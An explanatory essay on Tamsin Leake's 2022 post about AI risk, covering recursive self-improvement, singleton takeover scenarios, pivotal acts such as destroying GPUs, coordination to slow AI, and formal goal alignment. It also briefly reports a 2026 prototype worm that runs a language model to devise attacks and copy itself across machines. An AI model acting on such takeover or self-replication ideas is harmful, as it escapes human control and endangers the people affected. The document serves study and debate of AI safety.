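# Tamsin Leake's "my current outlook on AI risk mitigation" (2022)

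## The post, its author and the ideas it assumes

"My current outlook on AI risk mitigation" is an essay by the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from destroying humanity. Leake posted it in October 2022 on LessWrong, a community forum that hosted much of the early debate about the dangers of AI. Leake argues that an AI able to improve itself will probably take over the world within a decade or two, and that its goals will by default be fatal to us. The essay therefore argues that researchers should formally work out what goals an aligned AI would have before they build one.

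At the time, Leake was an independent researcher who kept a personal blog under the name carado and reposted some of its essays to LessWrong. One of these, from 20 August 2022, explained PreDCA, a proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which the AI works out which agents created it and then helps them. The post has 46 points and eight comments on GreaterWrong's *AI* page, an index of LessWrong posts on the subject. In the October essay, Leake turns from particular proposals to the question of what sort of alignment work is worth doing at all, given how the world is likely to go. The style is informal, with lower-case text and "probly" for "probably".

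Judging by readers' votes, the essay made a small impression on LessWrong. It is not among the fifty most popular posts of October 2022, which range from 75 points to the 499 of Elizabeth's medical memoir, *Luck based medicine* (2022). Many other posts that month were also about AI, including the second and third most popular, which were Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for AI catastrophe and a post by the user Raemon about how much AI content the site was carrying. Leake's essay drew about half a dozen comments. One reader called it "one of the clearest top-to-bottom accounts of the alignment problem", then quoted it passage by passage, agreeing with some and disputing others. Another summarized it in seven points.

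### The vocabulary

Alignment means making an AI system pursue goals whose fulfilment its makers, or humanity, would endorse. The editors of GreaterWrong's index distinguish a narrow version, in which an AI cures Alzheimer's disease without wrecking everything else, from an ambitious one, in which it does the right thing on the scale of an intergalactic civilisation. Leake aims for the ambitious version. An AI that fills the world with paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal, would meet neither standard.

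Recursive self-improvement is an AI improving its own design, then using the improvement to improve itself further. For example, a program might rewrite its own learning algorithm, become a better programmer as a result, and then do the next rewrite better. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that this process could lead to a runaway "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the idea since, wrote in the report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the key question is one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind gets from the thinking it puts into making minds larger, faster or better designed.

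A toy calculation makes clear why so much hangs on those returns. Say the first improvement is worth one unit, and each improvement makes possible another one *k* times its size. After *n* rounds the total gain is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹.

If *k* is 0.5, the total approaches 2, but if *k* is 1.5, it passes 6,000 by the twentieth round. Leake expects runaway growth, as in the second case. Real returns need not be constant, and Yudkowsky looked for hints about them in evidence including hominid evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess machines.

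The runaway ends in a singleton, a single agent with decisive control over the world's future. Leake, writing as carado, later gave an example in a post about two imaginary executives, Alice of ArmaggAI and Bob of BigModelsAI. They race to build the first superintelligence, and each wants a machine that would take over the universe and satisfy its builder's values. If Alice's machine is first, it becomes the singleton, and Bob's values count only as far as it cares about them. Such an agent need not have much contact with the world at first. In a forum exchange, Leake describes an initial AI that takes a single action, probably producing another AI, and argues that an intelligent system could design a very robust superintelligence from limited information, without interacting with its surroundings. Leake uses the term "fully aligned singleton", or FAS, for a singleton whose goals are good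 enough to be trusted with that much control.

Agent foundations is theoretical research on what goals, agents and decisions are, meant to apply to AI of any capability. A typical question is how a program can plan when it is part of the world it is planning for, so that its predictions change what it is trying to predict. Most alignment research starts instead with an existing machine-learning model and a fault in its behaviour.

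A pivotal act is a single deliberate action that ends the period in which someone could build a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's stock example is using a powerful but limited AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which people train large models. Leake's views are close to Yudkowsky's on other matters, but Leake does not call for a pivotal act in this essay. Leake considers it as one of three routes and leans towards another, building the fully aligned singleton directly.

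### The mood of 2022

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that had worked on alignment, and for much of that time on agent foundations, since long before large language models. By the early 2020s he had come to think the effort was failing. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, posted in November 2021, an anonymous participant asked what he would have the field's researchers work on if he could decide for them. He first replied that he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the only option left was to prepare for some unknown miracle, which in practice probably meant "trying to die with more dignity".

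Yudkowsky expanded the phrase "death with dignity" into its own post on 1 April 2022, under a title announcing that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. Readers could treat it as a joke because of the date, but few who knew his views did. The post gives "dignity" a semi-technical sense that recurs in Leake's writing. Yudkowsky measures it by humanity's log odds of survival, log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability of survival *p*, so doubling the odds earns one bit of dignity. Moving the odds from 1:1000 to 2:1000 therefore earns as much dignity as moving them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first change raises the chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point and the second by about seventeen points. Someone who believes the odds are terrible can use this scale to tell better work from worse, even when none of it is likely to save anybody.

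*AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky posted on 5 June 2022, is a long, serious list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. He called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants" but published it because publishing nothing seemed marginally less dignified. He declined to argue for two ideas that he expected readers to accept already, and Leake's reasoning relies on both. Orthogonality is the thesis that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a brilliant AI need not pursue any goal we would consider worthwhile. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. For example, a paperclip maker and a theorem prover would both do better with more resources and worse if somebody switched them off.

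Yudkowsky's post set the terms of the year's argument. It ranks first on GreaterWrong's list of LessWrong posts from 2022, with 929 points and 708 comments. Second, with 898 points, is a reply published two weeks later by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, listing where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. Many people who took the danger seriously thought the despair was excessive. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky used Yudkowsky's own vocabulary to disagree with him. He gave humanity a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the research communities working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He thought humanity was not stuck at the bottom of the curve that converts log odds into probability and might be somewhere in its steep middle, where a little extra effort raises the probability of success the most.

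People at MIRI were still arguing the pessimistic case in the month of Leake's essay. Nate Soares, who ran the institute and posts as So8res, was publishing a series called "2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion", and five of October's fifty most popular posts are his. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, So8res (2022) discussed the comparison between evolution and AI training, which also matters for Leake's argument. Evolution selected our ancestors for the number of descendants they left, yet humans invented contraception. If training an AI works at all like that, a system may do well by its trainers' measure while it is weak and turn out to have other goals once it has more options.

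### Leake and Orthogonal

In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit for research in agent foundations. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), published on 5 May of that year, described the organisation as "recently announced". In the announcement, Leake, by then a researcher with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's model of AI risk and hoped to talk with the institute about research and strategy. Leake also used MIRI's jargon, expecting Orthogonal to "produce a bunch of dignity in the face of high existential risk".

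Leake and Yudkowsky shared a view of the danger, including roughly when to expect it. Leake wrote in 2022 that a self-improving AI would probably arrive "this decade or the next". *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's position, says it would be moderately surprising if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and expects an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade. Leake and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Yudkowsky saw no way through by hard work alone, while Leake was hiring. In its announcement, Orthogonal expected significant progress within months to years, chiefly on QACI, an AI goal written entirely in mathematics.

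Leake also explained how Orthogonal, a small theoretical group, would fit in with other organisations. Others might try to "buy time" by holding their AI systems back, and Orthogonal meant to do the research that the time was for. It also hoped to do work that "cyborgism", the use of language models to speed up human researchers, would want to accelerate. It would be careful about what it published because Leake worried about "exfohazards", findings that do harm once they spread beyond the people who already have them. Here, that meant findings that would help someone build a more powerful AI. Orthogonal would normally use unlisted posts to show its work to outsiders. In a comment on how such secrecy should operate, Leake, whose profile gives the title of co-founder and head of research, argued that researchers who already knew of a hazard, or later found it through their own work, should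 remain free to discuss it.

### The argument in seven claims

Most of this came after the essay, but the reasoning behind it already existed in October 2022. Claims 3 and 6 below partly follow the wording of the reader who condensed the essay into seven points.

1. The resources it takes to destroy the world, on purpose or by accident, keep shrinking.
2. Probably in this decade or the next, an AI will arrive that can improve itself recursively until it becomes a singleton. From then on its goals determine the future of everything within its reach.
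3. The values we want are a very narrow target, and nobody has a solid idea of how to hit it. An AI will by default become misaligned as it generalises beyond human capabilities, so its takeover would probably kill us, and a botched attempt at alignment could end in something worse.
4. The best course may be to aim straight for a fully aligned singleton, without relying first on a pivotal act or on "sponge coordination", Leake's name for getting everyone who works on AI to build only weak, safe systems.
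5. Many of the current approaches to alignment are either vague about the hard part of the problem or unable to compete with unaligned AI. The tractable ones also risk making AI more capable, so researchers should choose their work for its relevance to the hard part over its tractability.
6. Machine learning produced highly capable unaligned systems, but nothing guarantees that it is also the shortest route to highly capable aligned ones. More formal research can give more robust guarantees, of the kind we would need before trusting an AI with control of the world.
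7. Researchers should therefore work out what "aligned" means, find the formal requirements that capture it, and only then build a system designed from the ground up to meet them.

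## Why Leake expected catastrophe, and three ways to avoid it

Leake's case for expecting catastrophe starts from the idea that destroying the world is getting easier, a trend that goes beyond AI. Leake likens this to the "Yudkowsky–Moore law of mad science", a half-joking rule that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If something like this rule holds, more people can cause a catastrophe each year, and eventually one of them will be careless or malicious.

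Computer security offers a small example of the trend. In *Import AI 467*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a prototype worm that runs a freely downloadable language model on a single hijacked graphics chip. The model devises a new attack for each machine the worm reaches, and the worm then copies itself onto that machine. It found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those and copied itself after 88% of those exploits, so about 37% of full attacks succeeded. The worm could not end the world, but it used one chip to tailor attacks to their targets, which used to take a skilled person.

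Leake expected AI to bring the trend to its climax by the end of the 2030s, when a system would improve itself until it was a singleton. The reader who went through the essay passage by passage thought the argument didn't need such a strong premise. In their view, the risk is that we attach "some mostly-worthless goal" to a powerful optimisation process and can't detach it, which could happen without self-improvement. For instance, companies and ministries might hand their decisions to many ordinary AI systems trained on the same bad measure of success, until nobody could switch them off. If the reader is right, the danger remains even if Leake's forecast is wrong. The remedies might differ, though, since a slow lock-in would leave more time to notice and object.

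The same reader doubted that machine learning was heading towards self-improvement. Their example was SayCan, a 2022 Google robot system in which a language model proposes actions and a second component estimates which ones the robot can carry out. SayCan seemed to them further from understanding its own workings than some 1990s robots, which were not close either.

### Self-improvement by late 2026

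That comparison is now outdated. By 2026 AI agents were writing large programs and running experiments on models much like themselves. In MirrorCode, a test by the research groups Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to rebuild a program by running it and observing its behaviour, without seeing its source code. Clark reported that Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 on one task that the testers thought would take a person two to seventeen weeks. AI models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly.

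Research has gone less well than engineering. Clark also described a study in which academics gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then had the original papers' human authors grade the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. The agent solved the engineering problems, but the authors rejected both of its papers, one with the lowest verdict of "strong reject", because the experiments were poorly motivated, the prose was impenetrable and neither paper contributed anything new. The agent had committed early to a narrow line of work and had difficulty changing course.

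Clark saw the same weakness in an earlier experiment, in which Anthropic tried to automate part of its research on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that may outperform them). The experiment succeeded only when a human researcher first pointed some of the agents in particularly good directions. Without that help, the agents made some progress but did not explore ideas creative enough to improve the results dramatically.

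A runaway of Leake's kind needs a system that can find the next improvement as well as build it, and the systems in these experiments were weaker at finding improvements. But OpenAI used an internal model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, which Clark saw as either a glimpse of creativity or great power applied where humans had already set the direction. People inside the AI companies are uneasy about the remaining gap. More than a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

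So Leake's forecast looks more plausible than it did in 2022, with more than a decade still to run. The evidence concerns only the part about AI improving itself. Several companies were competing at the frontier in 2026, and none of these experiments tested whether self-improvement would put one system so far ahead that the others couldn't catch up.

### The narrow target

A singleton would be good if its goals were good. Leake thought they would not be, because the values we want are "a very narrow target" and nobody had a solid idea of how to hit it. The target is narrow because leaving out almost any one thing we care about can spoil the rest. An AI that cared about human happiness but not about freedom or truth might drug us all. Training does not obviously help, since trainers can correct only behaviour they can judge. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour where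 trainers can judge it but different behaviour where they can't, so Leake expected misalignment by default once an AI generalises past human capabilities.

Leake predicted that we would probably die, "or worse, if for example we botch alignment". A partial success could be worse than a total failure. An AI with a goal unrelated to us would have no use for people and would presumably take the atoms and the energy. An AI whose makers had nearly succeeded would have a goal that involves people, and so a reason to keep them around. Suppose it had learned to keep every human alive for as long as possible, but had learned nothing about whether they were suffering or wanted to go on. It would then prevent their deaths, including suicides, indefinitely, so they could keep suffering long after extinction would have ended it.

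Another commenter thought that instead of our values, the AI could optimise for human *empowerment*, meaning our ability to fulfil whatever long-term goals we turn out to have. The commenter cited *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), in which Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques trained an agent to help another agent without telling it what the other one wanted. The helper earned reward by increasing the number of states the other agent could reach in the future. For example, if someone shut in a room can reach ten positions, and could reach thirty with the door open, the helper opens the door, whatever the person meant to do outside. In three simulated environments, such helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

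A third reader replied that "Human empowerment is a really narrow target too". That seems right at the scale Leake had in mind. Counting reachable states gives a million shades of wallpaper more weight than one chance to see a friend, unless somebody specifies which states matter. They also have to specify how far ahead to count, and whose options take priority when two people's options conflict. An AI that valued our options might stop us from using them, because committing to something usually closes off alternatives. The proposal replaces one hard thing to specify with another that may be easier, and clearly is easier in a small simulated world. But it leaves open how to make a very capable AI pursue empowerment rather than something that only resembled it in training.

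The passage-by-passage reader worried instead that the target might not have the form people assume. Alignment researchers often imagine a utility function that gives each possible physical state of the world a score. Many schools of moral philosophy do not define ethics that way, and the reader wasn't sure that even hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and pain, would fit.

### Three routes

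Leake considered three ways to avoid catastrophe. The first, sponge coordination, would keep every AI system "weak and safe just like a sponge". This would take little scientific progress but a great deal of cooperation, since a single group that refuses can undo the restraint of all the others. Leake thought it unworkable, and the passage-by-passage reader agreed, on the grounds that the present situation "is fundamentally not an equilibrium" and that we can't turn it into one just by trying.

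An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Take two AI companies that can each brake or race, with made-up payoffs in which a higher number is better and A's comes first:

| | B brakes | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A brakes** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer mutual braking to mutual racing. But each gains one point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability *p* and fine it *F* points, the average fine for racing is *pF*, and braking becomes the better choice for both when *pF* is greater than 1. So restraint can be an equilibrium if someone can check for cheating and punish it.

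The reader's objection goes further, because the payoffs will change. Humans are themselves "rapidly becoming unbounded optimizers", in the reader's phrase, so the reward for racing grows. If Leake is right that destruction keeps getting easier, the number of groups to inspect grows too. An agreement that could restrain five companies with giant data centres might fail with five hundred that have ordinary ones. The reader concluded that a solution would have to change much more than the building of very powerful AI.

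A pivotal act does not need everyone's consent. It requires an AI strong enough to stop all dangerous projects, yet limited enough for its makers to trust it with that one job. Leake's reservation was about relations with the industry. In 2022 alignment researchers were free to work and the largest AI companies were at least talking to them, but Leake did not know how long that would last if the companies came to think the researchers were trying to harm their productivity. The reader answered that no real solution could avoid reducing some AI company's productivity, and compared looking for one to upgrading a bird to a jumbo jet while keeping it alive throughout. Leake could accept this and still think cooperation is worth keeping for now, since the worry was about what researchers could lose before any such act is possible.

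Leake leaned towards the last route, aiming "straight for FAS" without building a weaker aligned AI first. It appealed because one group could do it, whereas coordination needs everybody. But the group has to succeed on its first try, and before anyone else launches an unaligned singleton. Leake later wrote that the technical requirement is an AI aligned enough to recognise terrible outcomes as terrible and capable enough to prevent them, which must reach both thresholds before it does irreversible damage.

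Leake was answering someone who argued that no AI could stay safe, because selection would gradually favor AI systems that create the conditions their hardware needs, and machines tolerate temperatures and pressures that kill people. Leake replied that an aligned singleton would notice this danger as well as we can and choose a policy that avoided it, if necessary by shutting down itself and every other AI. Its decisions, rather than selection, would then determine conditions on Earth. This is a fair answer if the AI has passed both thresholds, but it doesn't explain how to get an AI past them, and Leake's own premise is that nobody knows how.

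That makes it hard to agree with the reader who condensed the essay into seven points and called the fully aligned singleton the *easiest* route. This route avoids a political problem that looks hopeless, but it requires solving a technical one that also looks hopeless. Writing about Orthogonal's plans in 2023, Leake did not expect to save half of possible worlds, or perhaps even a tenth, and hoped only to be responsible for most of the worlds that do get saved.

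One commenter saw no need to choose among the three. In their scenario, AI policy first keeps systems sponge-like for a while. A well-meaning laboratory then carries out a pivotal act with an AI that is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. This ends the period in which anyone could destroy the world, but everything then depends on the people operating that AI. The fully aligned singleton comes last. The commenter thought it "kinda unlikely" that such a singleton would be the first highly capable AI. If so, Leake's favoured route needs one of the others to give it more time. The sequence works only if the pivotal act succeeds and its operators then give up an enormous amount of power.

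### The dispute over pivotal acts

LessWrong readers also disagreed outside Leake's comment section about what counts as a pivotal act. In a later exchange about slowing AI down, one participant contrasted "unilateral pivotal acts" with efforts backed by governments. Another replied that pivotal acts aren't inherently unilateral, and that an international moratorium would be one if it lasted long enough to help. This second participant thought a moratorium enforced by existing means would probably collapse before alignment theory caught up, but that limited AI systems could help sustain it, for instance by improving computer security and chip tracking. Since "GPUs don't grow on trees", the participant argued, a ban could then last as long as necessary.

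The first participant was unpersuaded. They could not imagine a consensus for using superhuman enforcement tools even inside one American agency, let alone between the United States and Europe. The act would therefore surprise almost everyone with influence over the world, and the resulting distrust and conflict might raise the risk of extinction even if the act delayed dangerous AI. A moratorium counts as a pivotal act under the definition whether or not other people agreed to it, but their agreement was what mattered most to this participant.

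Others objected to the concept itself. One critic complained that it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of useful actions and pushes people towards heroic plans. The critic pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power station safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that failures don't spread, rather than by making one strong intervention. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nobody would design a safety programme around that. The critic preferred to look for forces that pull in a good direction, such as market incentives. They guessed that developers would increasingly want alignment because it is useful, but doubted that this would be enough.

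A defender replied that general truths about complex systems tell us little about a situation this unusual. On this view, AI destroys the world by default, and no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately does something large. Staying vague may feel more hopeful only because it spares people from working out their plans in detail. A third participant was unsure about the concept but thought it guarded against the common mistake of making plans that sound helpful but would never end the danger.

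The two sides disagree less than it seems. The critic accepted that someone should ask where a plan safely ends, and mainly disputed the claim that small changes don't add up. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a middle position, suggesting that humanity could change course through many acts by many people and institutions. This requires more coordination but involves less extreme risks. Much depends on how bad the default outcome is. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, a follow-up to Karnofsky's *Success without dignity*, distinguishes a plan, which you need if doing nothing means certain failure, from a playbook of actions that each improve the odds. Leake and the defender think we need a plan.

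### Coordination since the essay

In October 2025 hundreds of scientists, politicians and artists urged a suspension of work on artificial general intelligence, SiliconANGLE reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The AI companies themselves have since asked for some form of coordination. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that an AI might become able to develop its own successor, and promised to help build the means for a credible slowdown or pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Days later OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

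The employees' statement followed in July. Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of Anthropic. They observe that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters in a game like the one above because a company that would slow down if others did needs to know that they would too. But the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sponge coordination would go much further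 by forbidding powerful systems altogether.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI capabilities growth so that work on the risks could keep up. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down voluntarily and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their proposal was an attempt to capture their regulators. Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

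The reader's point about equilibrium has held up well so far. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position much as the table above does. Most serious proposals aim to make cheating easier to catch. Lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories for a jointly negotiated framework that third parties could verify. In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among them outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These are still proposals, but governments have shown that they can delay a product. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls took two Anthropic models offline for several weeks. Delaying a release is easier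 than controlling research inside a company, where self-improvement would happen.

Amodei conceded that competition with China also limits any slowdown, because democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones. If that lead were nine months, a one-year delay would put the Chinese companies ahead. Leake had reached a similar estimate in 2023, writing that Orthogonal greatly favoured governance and coordination but expected them to gain "a few years at most". Leake also feared that warnings about AI would backfire, because governments might hear mainly that AI was powerful and join the race.

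Even a few years would matter to Leake, who had presented the organisation in *Orthogonal* as doing the research that such time was for. In a separate forum exchange, Leake favoured donating to groups like PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI, over investing in the chipmaker Nvidia, even if the investor meant to donate the profits to PauseAI later. Leake thought ten million dollars would be a lot for such groups, but admitted to not being very well informed. Leake was comparing donations with buying shares, so we can't infer from this exchange whether Leake would have put campaigning ahead of alignment research.

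## The case for defining the goal before building the AI

Building a fully aligned singleton requires a method for giving it the right goals. Leake thought most of the methods available in 2022 would fail, and explained why by picturing the unsolved part of alignment as a tall rectangle, with what researchers already know how to do at the bottom and a full solution at the top. Each proposal sits somewhere in between. It is tractable if carrying it out would take little work (the distance below it), and relevant if getting from there to a full solution would take little more (the distance above it). A filter that blocks bomb recipes is very tractable, but it has almost no bearing on what a superintelligence would want.

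Leake complained that most proposals were either "handwavey" or "uncompetitive". A handwavey proposal has poor relevance because nobody can explain how it would still work once an AI improves itself. The usual test in 2022 was what Soares called the "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities start to generalise widely and its alignment does not keep up. An uncompetitive proposal assumes an AI that never improves itself, and Leake expected a self-improving AI to overtake it.

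A proposal is uncompetitive if another offers a better combination of relevance, tractability and quality of the resulting world, so there is no reason to spend years on the weaker one. The reader who went through the essay passage by passage accepted the complaint but defended vague and uncompetitive plans as steps toward better ones.

### Relevance before tractability

The problem is hard because few proposals are both tractable and relevant. Leake put relevance first, partly because a self-improving AI has to pass its goal on to each new version of itself. Leake pointed out that humans are in a sense the first step in that chain, and that we are finding it very hard to pass our goals on to AI. Even if each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the goal would survive a hundred redesigns only about 37% of the time.

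Leake also worried that people would use whatever they could implement. A team might launch an AI based on a plan whose flaws it had not noticed, or one that was only half right. For example, a plan that averages everybody's values would give some weight to people who want there to be a hell.

Finally, tractable work may speed up AI capabilities. Leake was starting to have this concern about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues more broadly that aiming an AI requires understanding it, which also reveals where it is wasting effort. He guesses that most alignment research that might be useful will produce its first big capability gains before its first big alignment gains. If so, choosing relevant work would still speed up capabilities, but it could produce more alignment progress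 in exchange, which is all Leake asked for.

One commenter found the ranking odd, since tractability is part of what makes work relevant. If neural networks are too difficult to align, interpretability could be valuable for proving it. But the people building neural networks may never see evidence of the danger if everyone who worries about AI moves to other work. This is a good objection because the rectangle measures distance to a technical solution. It doesn't count the value of evidence that might persuade companies and governments to stop, although such evidence helps only if they act on it.

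### A goal that can be written down

Leake's alternative was to define the goal formally first, and then build something to fit it, with or without machine learning. The simplest case is a machine that chooses its action by the rule

*a*\* = argmax *U*(*a*), over all *a* in *A*.

*A* is the set of actions open to the machine, *U* scores each action, and argmax picks the one with the highest score. Leake thought most other approaches produced only "heuristics", learned habits that work in familiar situations. Usually nothing in such a system stores the values we want, so we have little idea what it will pursue once its abilities extend to new situations. With an explicit *U*, we can at least ask beforehand whether maximising it would be good.

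Leake borrowed an analogy to cryptography from Vanessa Kosoy. Cryptographers prove theorems of the form "if this function is hard to reverse, this protocol is secure". Such a theorem covers every attack that fits the model, including those nobody has thought of. Kosoy acknowledged that the assumptions remain unproved, and expected that safe protocols for advanced AI would also take a lot of hard work.

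The passage-by-passage reader liked the emphasis on formalism and trustworthiness but asked Leake to check whether one leads to the other. It need not, because a proof that a machine maximises *U* is no evidence that *U* is what we want. If *U* counts smiling faces, the machine may reliably cover the planet with photographs of them. Nobody can test *U* on a superintelligence and then start again, whereas cryptographers can leave an assumption open to attack for decades before relying on it. Formalism moves much of the risk from the machine to the definition of *U*. That is still progress if people can inspect the definition more easily than billions of network weights, which seems likely if it is short but doubtful if it is very long.

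It may also be hard to find a definite goal to define. *The self-unalignment problem* treats alignment as a relation between an AI and the people it serves. What alignment means therefore depends on those people, and people have conflicting wishes. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting one. A formal requirement has to specify which wish counts, or how to decide.

The same reader's doubt about scoring physical states is easier to answer. Two worlds could be identical now, atom for atom, even though somebody broke a promise in the past of only one of them. Any score for the present state would be the same for both, but a score for actions could differ, and Leake's *U* scores actions. A commenter on Leake's later work had a deeper worry, that their own morality relied on fuzzy pattern recognition which no simple formula could replace. A formal goal might avoid this problem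 by referring mathematically to a person's judgement instead of spelling out a morality, as QACI attempts to do.

Leake wanted AI "aligned to a cosmically robust extent" and thought anything weaker meant death for everyone. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith rejects that standard, calling it unnecessarily ambitious to focus on AI that we would happily give arbitrary power. The difference comes largely from their forecasts of how power will be distributed. A singleton would have arbitrary power whether or not we wanted it to, but a lower standard may be enough if power stays divided.

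### Eventually aligned

"You do not align AI; you build aligned AI", Leake wrote as carado in the May 2023 essay for Orthogonal, which turned the approach into a two-part plan. Researchers would write a formal goal that leads to good worlds when pursued, and design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it. They would work by "backchaining", starting from a remotely plausible story of how the world is saved and asking what it requires.

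The goal was to consist entirely of mathematics, because an AI's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, changes as it learns. For example, its trainers might find something in its network that corresponds to "person" and make the AI protect whatever fits. If the AI later develops a better theory of minds and replaces that concept with twenty finer ones, the instruction may apply to nothing, or to the wrong things. A mathematical statement, such as "17 is prime", keeps its meaning whatever the AI learns about physics or psychology.

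One commenter replied that mathematics could shift too, since philosophers still dispute its foundations. This seems a minor worry, because those disputes rarely change the result of a definite calculation. A more serious worry is that the goal has to refer to our world at some point, which can bring back the trouble with concepts.

Leake wanted an "eventually aligned" goal, meaning one that gives good outcomes from some level of capability upward, however capable the AI becomes. On an invented capability scale from 0 to 100, a trained chatbot might behave well up to 40 and unpredictably after that. An eventually aligned goal might give bad results below 60 and good ones from there upward, so its makers would have to be sure the AI was past 60 when they launched it. To judge a goal, Leake imagined giving it to a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power and considered whether the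 oracle would act well. If it would, the remaining task would be to design an AI that does well enough with limited computing power.

Leake's 2022 essay already said it might be hard to get from eventual alignment to continuous alignment, where the AI behaves well at every capability level on the way up. A commenter on the 2023 plan wanted nearly the opposite of eventual alignment, an AI whose capability researchers could raise slowly, solving easy problems first and stopping at the lowest level that ends the danger. An eventually aligned goal offers the least assurance at low capability levels, the only ones anybody can test safely.

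Leake hoped that once a design existed, the large AI companies might agree to merge and help build it. Even so, Leake admitted that "we still mostly die" and defended the plan only as the best one available.

### Five years or fifty

Leake also argued in 2022 that if aligning machine-learning models is impossible or would take 50 years, and aligning something different could take as little as five years, then we need to align something different. Leake offered these figures as possibilities, and the argument leaves out how likely each route is to work.

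Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 15 years. If a route finishes by then, its value is its chance of working; otherwise its value is zero. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Trained models | Formal goal | Chance of success by year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 years, 80% | 5 years, 10% | Trained 0%, formal 10% |
| B | 12 years, 30% | 5 years, 10% | Trained 30%, formal 10% |
| C | 12 years, 30% | 5 years, 40% | Trained 30%, formal 40% |
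| D | 50 years, 80% | 25 years, 40% | Both 0% |

Case A is the one Leake had in mind. In case B the formal route is still seven years faster, but the slower route is the better choice because it is more likely to work and both meet the deadline. In case C, raising the formal route's chance of working to 40% makes it the better choice again. In case D only a later deadline would help, and that again raises the problem of coordination.

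The 50-year guess is also uncertain. If the chances from case A still hold and *q* is the probability that work on trained models finishes in time, that route is worth 0.8*q*, which is more than the formal route's 0.1 when *q* is above one in eight. A fairly small doubt about the guess is therefore enough to change the decision. Leake later suspected that the formal plan would save fewer than 10% of worlds, so the case for putting it first depends on the trained route being close to hopeless.

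The field can pursue both routes. If the two routes in case B succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37%, compared with 30% for trained models alone. Those seven percentage points are a decent reason for some people to work on formal research, but they don't justify telling everybody to align something else.

### How fast is formal work?

The commenter who had proposed human empowerment disputed both of Leake's figures. The commenter asked why the foundational approach would now succeed in five years, when people had pursued it for over 20 with very few signs of progress and its main founder seemed to have given up. The commenter also asked why, after the success of deep learning, anyone should assume that aligning it would take 50 years.

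When the anonymous participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* asked Yudkowsky, the founder, whether his grim outlook was mainly due to technical or social difficulties, he said technical. That counts against formal work, which was supposed to solve the technical part. But it is weak evidence for working on trained models, because he saw no way to succeed through hard work of any kind. Two decades of effort by a small group are also weaker evidence of a problem's difficulty than the same effort by a large field.

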